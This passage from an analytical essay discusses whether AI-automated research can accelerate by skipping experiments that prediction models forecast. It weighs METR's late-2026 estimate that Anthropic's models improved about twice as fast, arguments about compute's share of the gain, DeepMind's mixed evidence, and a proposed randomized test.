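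Better records would lower the rate by making predictions more accurate, as they did in Wang and colleagues' study. A company that automates its research could log every run, including the failures, and let every copy of its AI read the log. Human researchers have never had a comparable log. The predictors are also improving, although the average error in TasteVal's prediction test has fallen much more slowly than the compute multiplier has risen.

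However, a laboratory accumulates experimental records only as fast as its chips can run experiments. Suppose it makes progress ten times as fast without buying more chips. It still runs about as many experiments per month, so it has only a tenth as many results for each step of progress. If its methods change ten times as often, the predictor will have to rely more on records from older settings, which helped less in Wang and colleagues' tests. This is the most serious form of the argument that taste depends on experience, because it implies that faster research could itself make prediction harder.

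The more records a predictor needs, the more serious this problem is. Lin and colleagues needed only 236 real runs to keep their predictor useful while the proposals changed. If a few hundred small runs are enough for each new setting, a large laboratory could supply them within days, but each setting might take months if the predictor needs results from full-sized models.

A laboratory doesn't have to know in advance whether its error rate will rise, because random audits would detect a rise. In a fast takeoff, though, it would have to audit a larger sample, since ten times as much work would depend on the predictions made between audit results.

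### Measured acceleration in late 2026

AI research already seems to have sped up at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR staff studied the company for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they reviewed data on computing, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

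Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also discloses that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

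If skipped experiments explained the whole acceleration, then by the ceiling formula Anthropic would have eliminated waits that used to take up 47 percent of its research time. No public evidence suggests this. AI could instead have doubled the pace by writing code faster, fixing bugs, choosing experiments better or running more of them.

Some evidence points to more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing for them. In his formula, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. If AI doubles the researchers' productivity and the company doubles their computing, progress doubles, but AI accounts for only 55 percent of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the total acceleration to AI.

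The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get more chips without the price rising steeply. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, notes that AI's share would return to 80 percent if the cost of extra computing rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. It also reports that one Anthropic researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" to see what works, and that another was now limited by ideas and computing but no longer by code. They sound like people who run many experiments, though they might also be rejecting a larger share of their ideas without testing them.

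Anthropic's safety policy also doesn't specify how AI must speed up research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. She judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. A laboratory could cross either threshold while running every experiment it planned.

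Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasizes that METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. But a company that can still buy chips may not have reached the point where waiting for experiments limits its progress. A doubling is well below the ceiling for a project that is mostly waiting, so the data can't show what would happen near that ceiling.

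The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

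A steady index doesn't show that skipping experiments fails. DeepMind's researchers may have skipped few experiments, or they may have saved a lot of time while the remaining problems became harder. Faster coding would also have little effect on the index if training runs were already the main limit.

To isolate the effect, a laboratory could randomly divide similar projects into two groups with the same AI systems and number of chips. One group would run every planned experiment, and the other could skip those whose results it confidently predicted. The laboratory would then compare how long the groups took to reach results of the same quality, including time spent repairing mistakes.
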